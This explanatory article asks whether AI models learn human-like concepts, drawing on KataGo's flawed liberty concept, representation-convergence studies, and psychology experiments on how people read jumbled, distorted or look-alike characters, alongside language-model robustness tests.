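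One commenter agrees that minds need to live in mostly the same environment, but argues that they don't need similar senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts once human capabilities had grown enough. On this view, the environment contains a discrete set of natural concepts. Weak minds pick up different subsets of them, depending on their senses and goals, while highly capable minds end up using nearly all of them, because reasoning without them is either wrong or enormously inefficient. The commenter says the hypothesis would be falsified if capable, general-purpose minds with different goals or limits failed to converge. Another commenter points out that deaf-blind people can learn the concepts that everyone else has.

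The reply is persuasive about radio waves. If it is right, more capable text models should recognise more look-alike characters, and a weak model's failure to recognise them is little evidence against the hypothesis. But anyone could then attribute any failure to a lack of capability, so a fair test would require researchers to specify the necessary level of capability before seeing the results.

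### Near misses and strange mistakes

Go is a harder case for the hypothesis, because the program KataGo had all the information it needed. Players capture a connected group of stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. Few concepts in Go are simpler or more useful, yet KataGo, which plays far better than people, seems to have learned a slightly different one. Its version matched the real concept almost everywhere in normal play, but much weaker human players could beat KataGo by steering the game towards positions where the two differed.

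One conjecture is that the near miss occurs because the program passes a liberty count from stone to stone along a group without recording which stones it has already visited. This works for a group that branches like a tree but fails for one that closes into a ring. A ring of eight stones around a single empty point, in the open board, has 13 liberties, but counting around the ring twice would give 26. Large rings are rare in ordinary games, so training would do little to favor the correct method over the faulty one, which needs less memory.

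On a strong version of the hypothesis, natural concepts attract any learner, so KataGo should have learned the concept itself once it got close, not a corrupted version of it. Defenders can reply that KataGo nearly learned the right concept, and that training designed to make it robust would close the gap. That may be so, but then convergence sometimes has to be engineered. A perturbation test that sampled changes only from ordinary games would have found almost perfect agreement between KataGo and people, so such tests also need rare cases, preferably chosen by someone trying to make the model fail.

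The other argument starts from mistakes. Image classifiers reached roughly human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while still making errors on unusual photographs that people wouldn't make. If concepts came from the world, one might expect models to go wrong where people do. (Some of the errors are understandable, such as taking a dark, shiny stone for a sea lion.)

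The usual reply is that these classifiers matched people on only one collection of photographs and did much worse on other visual tasks, so they didn't need good concepts of whole objects. Their simpler internal features, such as detectors for edges, curves and colours, look familiar to people. A critic can answer that if the classifiers were only at an earlier stage of the same development, their mistakes should resemble those of small children. Researchers could check this. If they find no resemblance, there is more than one set of concepts at the same level of ability. The usual reply also assumes that the strange errors are only errors, but some come from patterns that do predict the right label and that people don't use.

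### Do models converge on each other?

Researchers have measured convergence between models much more often than convergence between models and people. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) surveyed evidence that neural networks were coming to represent data in similar ways. They also found that as vision models and language models grew, items that were close together in one kind's representations were more often close together in the other's. They proposed that the models were converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they named after Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances.

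Their main measure uses pairs of images and captions, here 1,024 from Wikipedia. A vision model turns each image into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space, and a language model does the same with each caption. For each pair, the researchers find the ten images nearest to its image and the ten captions nearest to its caption, then count how many pairs appear in both sets. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of the ten neighbours that match. One typical combination of models scored 0.135, so about 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched on average, whereas 0.1 would match by chance.

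A philosophical objection is that this agreement may have nothing to do with reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models share structure but calls the Platonic interpretation unmotivated, partly because an underlying reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. Training on photographs that people chose to take and captions that people wrote could also produce shared structure by itself.

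*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity scores rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. Models that describe each item with more numbers get higher scores by chance. So do models with more layers, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match.

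To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, recomputed the best match, and repeated this many times. That gave a threshold t, which unrelated representations would exceed only about 5% of the time. They then rescaled the real score s, where 1 is the highest possible:

calibrated score = (s − t) / (1 − t), or 0 if s is below t

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole pattern of similarities among the items. Its correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall layout, and called this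 the Aristotelian hypothesis.

Even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the measurement with up to 15 million image-caption pairs to choose neighbours from, and the score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models agreed far more, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be any other car, which both kinds of model will find. In a large one, a vision model may pick a car seen from the same angle while a language model picks a caption about the same make. Longer captions raised the score, but the gains stopped somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions can't be the whole explanation.

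### Two attempts to sort out the disagreement

Later in the year, two papers tried to work out what was converging. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global score that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items into a single network with the shortest possible total length of links, then counts the links that the two networks share.

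After calibration, this score also rose with model size. When You and colleagues additionally required the linked items to be at similar distances in both models, agreement fell at about the same rate on the local and global scales. A fairly strict version of this requirement left 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global one. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

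Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubted that the new score is global. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and in the paper's data these links made up about 88% of those that the two models shared. Most of the score therefore repeats what the nearest-neighbour score already measured.

Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration. The threshold for CKA depends on the layer with the highest chance score, and in some model families that score rises faster with model size than the real score does. For one family, LLaMA-1, calibration changed the correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85, though with only three model sizes neither figure means much. When they compared layers at fixed positions instead of searching for the best match, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families they tested. They therefore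 regard global convergence as an open question. These trends are also fragile. For another family, a different but ordinary way of scaling the numbers before comparison reversed the trends in both CKA and the nearest-neighbour score, from strongly positive to strongly negative.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the score's collapse in large collections to the fact that it measures finer agreement as the collection grows. Ten neighbours make up 4% of a collection of 256 images but only 0.06% of a collection of 16,384. This explanation doesn't show that vision and language models agree at the finer level. In their tests, the score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 between those two sizes, while language models that differed only in their random starting point agreed almost as well at the larger size.

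The most recent measurements give mixed evidence of convergence. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models, including newer ones for which Koepke and colleagues had found that the trend levelled off. With detailed captions written by people, models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge still agreed more with a vision model (a correlation of 0.66). With short synthetic captions, the correlation was only 0.26. Scores on a test of mathematical reasoning showed no significant relationship with agreement, which makes sense if the shared structure concerns what things are and look like. The best pairs of separately trained vision and language models had agreement scores above 0.3, higher than some models trained specifically to match images with text, but well below the roughly 0.5 that two models of the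 same kind reach.

Models are also similar in how they use their internal states. For each word, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) found the internal direction that most increases a language model's tendency to produce it, and did the same for the classes of an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped one model's directions onto another's, including for words left out of the fitting. After a similar rotation into an image generator, a word's direction changed the object in the picture. This effect on the output is better evidence of a shared concept than the closeness of the directions alone.

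### What similarity scores and perturbation tests each miss

These measurements compare models with one another, so they provide evidence about whether minds converge, but not about whether those minds converge on human concepts. Two models could agree perfectly and both be wrong about liberties in Go. Even a similarity score between a model and people's judgements would leave out much of what a perturbation test is meant to measure.

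The main reason is that a score only covers the items in the collection. Suppose two language models have the same ten nearest neighbours for each of 1,024 captions, all in ordinary spelling. We still couldn't infer where either model would put a caption with an "a" replaced by its Cyrillic lookalike. One might keep it next to the original, while the other might move it among Russian text. An average can also hide a few bad failures, such as KataGo's trouble with rings.

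Each score is also unaffected by certain differences, by design. If a model's distances are all stretched unevenly but keep their order, the nearest-neighbour score stays the same, while CKA can drop sharply. A high score at some layer also doesn't mean that the model's answers depend on that layer. Herbst and colleagues found that agreement never peaked at the final layer, the one closest to the output, and was sometimes far lower there.

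Perturbation tests don't measure how a model relates words to one another. One model might place "hardware" close to "hammer" and "nails", and another might place it close to "software" and "laptop". Both could pass every test of spelling and lettering, yet they would make different predictions about what a hardware shop sells. A similarity score computed on ordinary words would detect this difference.

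Adding altered copies to the collection combines the two methods. If the collection contains "hardware", its Cyrillic imitation and "hardwire", a model that reads as people do should place the imitation closer to "hardware" than it places "hardwire". Vision and language models did worst on this kind of fine-grained comparison in the large collections. Here, researchers can check the ordering against people's answers instead of another model's.

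## Experiments on human readers

To test a model with human-invariant perturbations, researchers first need to know which changes people ignore. A jumbled word can slow readers who still recognize it, so psychologists record how long readers take as well as what they answer. They time whole sentences or single words, and for single words the differences are a few milliseconds (ms).

### How masked priming works

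Masked priming measures what readers take from a string when they have no time to think about it. In each trial, a row of symbols such as ####### appears for half a second. A string called the prime then replaces it for about 50 ms. The target appears next in the same place, covering the prime before most people can notice it. It stays until the volunteer presses one key for "word" or another for "not a word". Experimenters usually show the prime and target in different cases or sizes, so that overlapping shapes can't explain the result.

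The measure is the time that a prime saves:

priming effect = mean time after an unrelated prime − mean time after the prime being tested

Kinoshita, Robidoux and colleagues (2013), in *Visual similarity effects on masked priming*, tested 37 students on words such as "abandon". The students responded in 557 ms on average when the prime was an unrelated word, such as PRODUCT, and in 504 ms, or 53 ms faster, when it was the same word in capitals. If an altered version of the word speeds up responses by about as much, the alteration has hardly affected the early stages of reading.

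As a prime, 484NDON works about as well as ABANDON, although anyone can see that it isn't the usual spelling. Priming therefore doesn't measure what readers would say about a string if they could see it clearly.

### Letters apart from their shapes

The main evidence for abstract letter identities comes from changing case. Bowers, Vigliocco and Haan (1998), in *Orthographic, phonological, and articulatory contributions to masked letter and word priming*, compared words that look similar in both cases, such as kiss and KISS, with words that don't, such as edge and EDGE. Similarity made little difference to how well the lowercase word primed the uppercase one, though it should have made a large difference if priming depended on shape. The results for single letters were mixed. When a letter's two forms looked different, one primed the other if volunteers had to name it, but not in a variety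 of other tasks. The single-letter results don't fit easily with the simplest version of the theory, in which readers discard each letter's shape before using the letter for anything else.

Shape did matter a great deal when digits replaced letters. In *R34D1NG W0RD5 W1TH NUMB3R5*, Perea, Duñabeitia and Carreiras found that M4T3R14L speeds up recognition of MATERIAL. As Kinoshita and colleagues recount, it helped almost as much as the word itself, while M5T6R28L, whose digits don't resemble the missing letters, helped little more than a string with the wrong letters. Kinoshita and colleagues point out that this is a different question from whether shape matters between upper and lower case. Readers have learned to treat "a" and "A" as equal evidence for the same letter, but a 4 belongs to no letter, so it can count as an A only by looking like one.

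Their own experiment compared digits that look like the missing letters with letters that do:

| Prime shown for 40 ms | Replacement for A and B | Time to accept "abandon" type words | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABANDON | None | 504 ms | 53 ms |
| 484NDON | Similar digits | 509 ms | 48 ms |
| HRHNDON | Similar letters | 519 ms | 38 ms |
| DWDNDON | Dissimilar letters | 527 ms | 30 ms |
| 676NDON | Dissimilar digits | 530 ms | 27 ms |
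| PRODUCT | Unrelated word | 557 ms | 0 ms |

The similar digits worked about as well as the original letters, and the similar letters were significantly worse. A separate check ruled out the explanation that H looks less like A than 4 does. Students saw one character for 40 ms and had to choose between it and its look-alike, and they were wrong about 44% of the time with both digits and letters, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Kinoshita and colleagues explain the difference by competition. H is a better match for H than for A, so it counts against the word "abandon". The digit 4 is also a better match for 4 than for A, but a reader deciding whether a string is a word expects only letters and doesn't consider digits.

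On this account, the task determines which alternatives the reader considers, and therefore which changes are harmless. Kinoshita and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found a similar effect with single letters. When volunteers judged whether two letters had the same name, "a" primed "A" as strongly as "c" primed "C". When the letters also had to match in case, the priming disappeared for pairs like "a" and "A".

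Letters that resemble the ones they replace help readers recognise a word, though much less than similar digits do. The first experiment in *Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?* found that NEVTRAL helped Spanish readers recognise "neutral" more than NEZTRAL did, with average times of 601 and 608 ms. Kinoshita and colleagues had found a gap of almost the same size, 8 ms, between HRHNDON and DWDNDON, but it wasn't statistically significant, and they concluded that a letter's resemblance to the one it replaces hardly matters. That conclusion now looks too strong, because the experiment with Spanish readers had over three times as many trials per condition, enough to distinguish the gap from chance.

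### Adding a stroke and leaving one out

Tolerance can also depend on the direction of a change. Spanish readers recognise FÁCIL ("easy") nearly as fast after "facil" as after the correct spelling, but "féliz" helps much less with FELIZ ("happy"). One explanation is that accents attract attention because they are separate marks. Solaja and Perea (2026) tested this in *Are letter features weighted asymmetrically during the early moments of lexical access?* using Serbian Cyrillic, in which Н and Њ differ by a stroke that is part of the letter itself.

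Solaja and Perea's 45 readers responded about as quickly after a prime that lacked the stroke (694 ms) as after the correct spelling (695 ms). They were slower when the prime had an extra stroke (707 ms, against 682 ms after the correct spelling). Solaja and Perea conclude that a feature that is present matters more than one that is missing. This makes sense if readers can easily miss a stroke in a brief glimpse but seldom see one that isn't there.

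Invariance defined by people's answers is symmetric, because if x gets the same name as x′, then x′ gets the same name as x. Priming shows that readers can still handle a change more easily in one direction than in the other. A test that adds accents to plain words may therefore be harder for people than one that removes them, even if both use the same pairs of letters, so researchers should report the two separately.

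### Distorted words and help from vocabulary

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that a website uses to keep out automated programs, traditionally by asking visitors to type a distorted word. People might solve it by slowly guessing at each letter, or their ordinary reading might tolerate the distortion. Hannagan, Ktori and colleagues (2012), in *Deciphering CAPTCHAs*, separated these explanations by using the distorted words as primes, shown for only fifty milliseconds so that readers had no time for deliberate guessing.

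They took words from a working CAPTCHA service, with wavy outlines and letters tilted by up to 45 degrees, and showed them to 24 French speakers before targets in normal print. The distorted words sped up responses and reduced errors when they matched the target. Normally printed primes helped more. So readers' early processing copes with a good deal of distortion, and still loses something to it. (Speed at solving CAPTCHAs no longer separates people from machines, but that doesn't affect a finding about how people read.)

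*Top-down feedback normalizes distortion in early visual word recognition* (Fernández-López, Solaja and colleagues, 2024) examines two possible sources of this tolerance. It could be entirely bottom-up, if the reading system's letter detectors accept a range of shapes. Alternatively, partly recognising a word could send activity back down to help identify its letters. This top-down feedback should help more with common words, which readers recognise faster.

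The study tested 240 Spanish speakers. For common words, a normally printed prime sped up responses by 32 ms and a distorted one by 23 ms, so distortion reduced the benefit by 9 ms. For rare words, the benefits were 46 and 19 ms, a reduction of 27 ms. Fernández-López and colleagues take this as evidence for feedback, since distortion reduced the benefit less for common words. This evidence is less direct than it seems, because distorted primes helped common and rare words by nearly the same amount. Most of the difference arose because normally printed primes helped rare words more.

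The same people also did a second task, in which they saw a word and then judged whether the target matched it. They could do this by comparing letters, without recognising the word. Distortion again reduced priming, from about 75 ms to 35 ms, but by the same amount for common and rare words. This may explain an older disagreement about feedback. Kinoshita and Lagoutaris, in *Priming by NUMB3R5 Does Not Involve Top-Down Feedback*, had argued against feedback partly because look-alike digits primed single letters as much as they primed three-letter words. They also used a matching task, and the later study suggests that such a task would not show feedback.

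### The order of the letters

Swapping letters changes their positions but not their shapes. "Jugde" primes JUDGE better than "jupte" does, which shows that readers get some benefit from the right letters in the wrong order. It was unclear whether readers track letter order using mental representations that no longer include shape, or whether confusion about a letter's shape also causes confusion about its position.

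*Are letter identity and letter order encoding functionally separable?* tested whether confusion between similar-looking letters makes readers worse at noticing their order. It used primes that swapped either letters that look alike, such as P and R, or letters that don't, such as L and S. If so, DERPESIÓN should prime "depresión" more effectively than EXPUSLIÓN primes "expulsión". The study compared each prime with a control in which other letters replaced the swapped pair.

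When 51 readers decided whether strings were words, they responded faster after primes with swapped letters than after control primes, by 15 ms when the letters looked similar and 10 ms when they didn't. In a matching task with another 51 readers, the differences were 20 and 22 ms. After allowing for differences between readers and words, the estimated effect of similarity was about 1 ms in each task, in opposite directions. An effect of a few milliseconds is still possible, as is a brief one that fades before the reader presses a key, but a large one is very unlikely. Readers therefore seem to process letter order largely separately from letter shape. In a perturbation test, a model's tolerance of odd-looking letters is thus weak evidence of whether it will treat jumbled letters as people do.

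### What jumbled text costs

In a 1976 thesis at Nottingham, Graham Rawlinson found that scrambling the middles of words did little to stop skilled readers from understanding a text. In September 2003, a message spread by email claiming that research at Cambridge University had found that the order of letters in a word doesn't matter, as long as the first and last are in place. The message was itself jumbled in this way, and most people could read it. No such research existed at Cambridge, and psychologists there traced the idea to Rawlinson's thesis.

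In *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, Rayner, White and colleagues (2006) measured how much jumbled letters hinder reading. They tracked the eye movements of 30 University of Durham students reading 80 sentences. In the jumbled sentences, about 40% of the words had two neighbouring letters swapped.

| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Slower by | Eye fixations per sentence | Average fixation |
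|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| In the middle | probelm | 227 | 11% | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| At the end | problme | 189 | 26% | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 | 36% | 13.0 | 259 ms |

All three kinds of swap slowed reading, and the last made the students read over a third more slowly. They still answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half of them said they hadn't understood a few words. Scoring only their answers would have made all three kinds of jumbling look harmless. Fully jumbled text would probably slow readers more, since most words in these sentences were intact.

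Replacing letters disrupts reading much more than swapping them. Rayner and colleagues cite a 1975 experiment in which reading time doubled when similar-looking letters replaced some in the middle of words (pncblem), and quadrupled when dissimilar letters replaced some at the beginning (fyoblem). Where a swap falls within a word's structure also matters. For example, "susnhine" is harder to read than "sunhsine" because its swap crosses the boundary between "sun" and "shine".

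The email was also easier to read than ordinary scrambled text for other reasons. *The 'Cambridge email'*, by researchers at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, lists several. The email's rule keeps the first and last letters in place, so words of two or three letters can't change and much of the grammar survives. In one of its sentences, eight of the 15 words were intact. Many of the swaps involved neighbouring letters, kept something of the word's sound and didn't produce another word, and the text was fairly predictable. The researchers wrote a version that follows the same rule without these advantages, beginning "Arcdocnig to racreesh at Cragdimbe Utinsivery", and it is far harder to read. The rule therefore doesn't define a set of changes that people ignore, because some strings that satisfy it are easy to read and others are close to illegible.

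### Reading as a guess from noisy evidence

Dennis Norris, a psychologist at the Cambridge unit, explains reading as inference from noisy evidence. This evidence, provided by the eye and brain, builds up over a few hundred milliseconds, and a fast reader stops as soon as there is enough to settle on a word. Someone who knows that a word contains R, E, A and D, but isn't yet sure of their order, can already settle on "read" because "raed" isn't a word.

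The mathematics is Bayes's theorem. The probability of a word given the evidence is

P(word | evidence) = P(evidence | word) × P(word) / total

where the total is the sum of P(evidence | word) × P(word) over every word the reader considers, and P(word) can reflect how common a word is.

As an invented example, suppose the page shows "slat" but "salt" is 20 times as common. If a first glance favours "slat" by 2 to 1, the odds of "slat" to "salt" are 2 to 20, so the reader should put the chance of "salt" at about 91%. If each later glance also favours "slat" by 2 to 1, "slat" moves ahead after four more glances, at 32 to 20. "Raed" is not a word, so it does not compete with "read", and the reader settles on "read" almost at once.

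This account explains why people have trouble with words that a swap turns into other words, and why context helps. Norris's computer model reads the Cambridge email correctly and still classifies "raed" as a nonword. The Cambridge researchers say that the model simulates a wider range of data than any other, though they don't claim that everyone in the field accepts the explanation. The finding that similar letters are no easier to swap than dissimilar ones is some evidence against it. Depending on its design, a model that works out letters and their order together from the same noisy evidence might confuse the order of similar letters, such as P and R, more than that of dissimilar ones, such as L and S.

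If Norris is right, the changes people ignore depend on their vocabulary as well as on how they see letters. The same swap is harmless in "raed" but troublesome in "slat" because "slat" is also a word. A model with a different vocabulary, or different estimates of how common words are, could therefore interpret a jumbled word differently from people even if it processed the letters exactly as they do.

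### Reading as a comparison of shapes

In *A compositional neural code in high-level visual cortex*, Agrawal, Hari and Arun (2020) offer an explanation that starts from vision. They first had people search for an odd letter among 15 copies of another. People find a T among N's faster than a W among N's, so W must look more like N than T does. From these search times, they worked out how ten imaginary neurons would respond to each letter if letters that are hard to tell apart produced similar responses.

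The code for a string is then a weighted sum of the codes for its letters. For two letters A and B,

r(AB) = w₁ × r(A) + w₂ × r(B)

where r is a neuron's response and the weights depend on position. The difference between AB and BA is (w₁ − w₂) × (r(A) − r(B)), so a neuron with equal weights can't tell them apart. Suppose one neuron responds 10 to A, 2 to T and 0 to U, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. It responds 6.8 to AT, 5.2 to TA and 0.8 to UT. Swapping the letters has moved its response by 1.6, and replacing the A has moved it by 6. This matches what people find when searching: TA is harder to spot among AT's than UT is.

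To apply this to reading, Agrawal and colleagues asked people to decide whether strings were words. The model predicts that people will be slow to reject PENICL, because its code is close to that of PENCIL, and quicker to reject EPNCIL. Across 450 non-words, the model's predictions correlated at 0.70 with people's response speeds. The correlation was 0.36 for edit distance, which counts the additions, deletions and swaps needed to turn one string into another. The letter code had more adjustable parameters, but it also predicted response speeds better when it was fitted to half the participants and tested on the rest (0.56 against 0.33). With weights taken from the search task and no refitting, its correlation was 0.39, which means that much of its success depends on tuning the weights to the reading task.

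The letter code contains no information about which letter pairs are common, yet it predicted results on the search task equally well for common and rare pairs. This counts against theories in which readers develop special detectors for frequent pairs such as TH. Experience still has an effect, since people told AB from BA faster when the letters were upright than when they were upside down. They told AA from BB equally fast either way, so familiarity may have made the weights less equal.

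The formula also implies that swapping two similar letters changes the code less than swapping two dissimilar ones, but the later priming study found no such difference. The two findings may concern different stages. The priming study used capitals for primes and lowercase letters for targets, so a code based on shape would have been less likely to carry over from prime to target. Agrawal and colleagues also used brain scans to place the letter code in a region that responds to objects in general, and the comparison with known words in another region, the visual word form area. However, the letter code correlated only weakly with activity in the first region, at 0.16.

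For anyone building a perturbation test, the letter code offers a better measure of the size of a jumble than the number of letters moved. Researchers could use it to match harmless and harmful changes before showing them to readers. (Psychologists have also begun comparing readers with artificial networks trained to read.)

### When the font matters

Many theories hold that the visual word form area, a patch on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere, represents letters independently of their shapes. If it did only that, changing a word's font should not change the area's activity. *A Matter of Font* (Labusch, Perea and colleagues, 2026) tests this prediction with brand names, which are a hard case because people nearly always see each one in the same typeface.

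Researchers scanned 29 Spanish speakers who judged whether each of 36 brands was related to transport. Each brand appeared once in its normal logo, once in another brand's typeface and once with uppercase and lowercase letters swapped. To stop people from relying on the rest of the logo, the researchers mixed in some false logos, such as the car maker Opel's name in the logo of the sportswear brand Puma.

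| Brand name | Response time | Correct | Activity in the visual word form area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 774 ms | 97.4% | Baseline |
| Different font | 813 ms | 95.3% | Clearly higher |
| Different case | 799 ms | 96.0% | No reliable rise |

Changing the case or the font of brand names slowed people down, but only the font change reliably raised activity in the region. The region may still respond to case. The data were almost equally compatible with an effect of case and with none, and the researchers did find a rise when they looked separately at the back part of the region. The alternative typefaces also differed from the originals in several ways, including thickness and serifs, so it is hard to tell which difference people reacted to. The study didn't include ordinary words in the same conditions, so it can't show that brand names are processed differently from other words.

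Labusch and colleagues suggest that people learn to ignore whatever varies. Readers see "house" in hundreds of typefaces and learn that the typeface doesn't matter, but they see a brand's name in only one, so they have no reason to ignore its typeface. Research on abbreviations fits this idea. In *What masked priming effects with abbreviations can tell us*, Kinoshita, Whiting and Norris found that the case of a prime made no difference for common words but did for abbreviations such as DNA. They conclude that readers don't lose the shape of letters early on, and that sensitivity to case reflects how memory stores the word. Even ordinary words take longer to recognise in an unfamiliar mix of cases, such as "PlAnE". *Case mixing impedes early lexical access* (Lien, Allen and Ruthruff, 2020) traces this effect to an early stage of recognition.

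People still recognised a brand in the wrong font more than 95% of the time, so font changes remain human-invariant for the task of naming the brand. But a reader's brain activity can also shift when the font changes, so a shift in a model's internal activity doesn't by itself show that the model differs from people.

### Asking people which words they can read

Priming experiments use a few carefully chosen changes, but Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, collected judgements on thousands of altered words to build the LEGIT data set. They wanted to map everything people can still read, since someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter isn't limited to subtle changes.

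The experiment used 7,600 common English words of 4 to 14 letters. To make each altered version, a program picked some letters at random and replaced them with characters from a pool of 12,287, which covers more than 100 scripts. For each letter, it ranked the replacements by how similar they looked, using one of three measures, and took one from a chosen place in the ranking. In the first round it replaced about half the letters on average, usually with roughly the 25th most similar character. Later rounds made the two altered versions of each word harder to compare by making these settings more alike.

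Raters saw two altered versions of a word side by side, without the original. They could answer that the first was more legible, the second was more legible, both were equally legible, or neither was legible. If a rater preferred the first, the researchers counted it as legible and left the second out of the legibility data, since they couldn't tell from the answer whether the second was legible.

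The 150 raters spent roughly two seconds on each pair, and three of them judged each pair in the test set. All three chose the same answer for 49.1% of pairs, two agreed for 43.6%, and all three differed for 7.3%. If they had picked among the four answers at random, all three would have agreed on about 6% of pairs and all differed on about 38%, so their judgements had some shared basis. Seth and colleagues removed the pairs on which all three disagreed, so the remaining test set overstates how much the raters agreed.

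Raters also never had to type the word they thought they saw, so someone who confidently misread "man" as "ban" would have called the word legible. Seth and colleagues left out three-letter words to reduce such mistakes, but people can misread longer words too. On the other hand, readers of real sentences have context, so many words that raters rejected would be readable in a sentence.

### How a model without eyes predicts legibility

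Seth and colleagues then trained models to predict the raters' judgements from an altered word and its original. The first task was to classify the altered word as legible or illegible. They scored it with F1, which combines the share of "legible" predictions that are correct with the share of legible words that the model identifies, and has a maximum of 1. The second task was to pick the more legible of two versions, where random guessing scores 0.5.

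| Method | Legible or not (F1) | More legible of two (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the same answer | 0.677 | 0.500 |
| Number of letters replaced and their similarity rank | 0.665 | 0.744 |
| Compare raw pixels | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| ByT5-small, a text model | 0.890 | 0.762 |
| Image model trained on one task | 0.886 | 0.835 |
| Image model trained on both tasks | 0.905 | 0.858 |

The number of letters replaced and their rank predicted legibility no better than always answering "legible", so legibility depends on more than how much a word has changed. The best model scored 0.960 on words where all three people agreed and 0.850 where only two did. Many of its errors are therefore on words that people disagree about.

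ByT5 did surprisingly well on the first task, coming within two points of the best image model even though it receives text as bytes, which don't encode the shapes of letters. Seth and colleagues suggest that it learned which characters look alike from web text, where people write "0" for "O" in the same contexts. Byte input also lets it represent any character, and its training text covered many languages.

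ByT5's score may also have less interesting explanations. Before the test, ByT5 trained on about 20,000 of the raters' judgements. None of the test words appeared in training, but the same replacement characters could, so ByT5 may have learned which substitutions raters accept, much like the lookup table in the sceptic's objection. Characters from the same script also tend to share bytes, which could help ByT5 distinguish accented Latin letters from symbols in other scripts, which are usually harder to read. Holding out whole scripts from training would show how much of its score depends on such clues.

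When trained on the first task alone, the image model scored slightly below ByT5, so its final lead came from training on both tasks together. The second task separates them better, with ByT5 doing worse than a simple comparison of pixels and far worse than the image models. ByT5 had learned roughly where people stop being able to read a word, but much less about which of two words they find easier to read. A text model can thus match people's yes-or-no judgments of legibility without capturing how letters look to them.

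Predicting whether people can read a word is a different task from reading it. Seth and colleagues also asked GPT-3, a leading language model of the time, to recover 1,000 words that raters had called legible. It recovered fewer as the share of replaced letters rose, and it did worse on these words than on words altered by an older method that didn't check whether people could read the result.

### Whose reading sets the standard

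Together, these experiments show that changes to text fall on a scale of difficulty, rather than forming a single set that people ignore. Removing a stroke from a prime had no measurable effect on Serbian readers, jumbling the middle letters of words reduced students' reading speed by 11%, and nobody could read some of the words in LEGIT. The difficulty of a change can also depend on how people see it. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), ten readers typed out words drawn as outlines within pictures. They got 99.7% right at 512 pixels across and none at 64.

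Readers also differ from one another. Rawlinson found one fast reader who noticed only four or five errors on a whole page of muddled text. Fifteen of the 29 people in the brand-name study didn't recognise at least one of the brands, so they were unlikely to notice that its usual typeface was missing. Dyslexia can change which differences matter. People tend to treat an object and its mirror image as the same thing, which is sensible for cups, but children have to unlearn this to tell b from d. *Mirror invariance dies hard during letter processing by dyslexic college students* (Fernandes, Pascual and Araújo, 2025) reports that the tendency persists in students with dyslexia.

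A perturbation test could handle this by recording the share of readers who recover each word, and how long they take, instead of sorting changes into those people ignore and those they don't. Three raters are too few to estimate that share. If 70% of readers can make out a word, all three raters will make it out only about a third of the time. With 100 readers, the margin of error on that 70% would be about nine points, small enough to tell whether a model fails on words that many people miss or on words that almost everyone can read.

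## Altered characters and spellings given to language models as text

Researchers test language models on altered text in two ways. In a restoration test, the model rewrites the text in ordinary spelling. In an answer test, the model does another task with the altered text, such as deciding whether a review is positive, and researchers check whether its answer changes. A model can pass one test and fail the other. It might restore "hаrdware" when asked to, yet give worse advice to a customer whose question contains the altered word. It might also answer a question correctly without being able to restore it, if it can guess the question from the unaltered parts.

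### People and early systems on altered sentences

Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) made an early comparison with people in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*. They replaced letters at random with other characters, chosen in three ways. One method compared small pictures of the characters pixel by pixel. Another matched official Unicode names, so a small Latin i could become any character whose name includes "small letter I". The third used a hand-picked list with one accent for each letter.

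The first two methods produced some poor replacements. Comparing pictures sometimes turned one letter into another, such as h into b. Matching names paired characters that look different, such as the Latin i and the Cyrillic и. The researchers therefore checked the results with six people, who typed out what they thought the original sentences said. Even when the program had replaced about 80% of the characters, people recovered at least 93% of them on average. They could use the rest of the sentence as context, unlike the raters in LEGIT, who saw single words. With the hand-picked accents, they restored 75% of sentences perfectly. They copied only 72.5% of unaltered sentences perfectly, because people make mistakes when they copy text.

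The language systems of the time did much worse, and their scores fell by up to 82% compared with clean text. With 40% of characters replaced, three programs that label parts of speech scored below 60% of their usual level. A program that converts spelling to pronunciation lost 40% of its performance with only 10% of characters replaced. A toxic-comment detector lost the least, 30% with 90% of characters replaced. However, guessing would have scored about half the maximum on the measure used, so the detector's score had less room to fall.

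These figures measure different abilities, because the people restored sentences while the systems labelled or classified them. Eger and colleagues chose restoration because labelling parts of speech would have required trained annotators. Comparing the two kinds of altered character is more informative. People found the hand-picked accents much easier than the characters matched by name, but the systems did about equally badly with both, apparently because they treated an accented letter as just another unfamiliar code.

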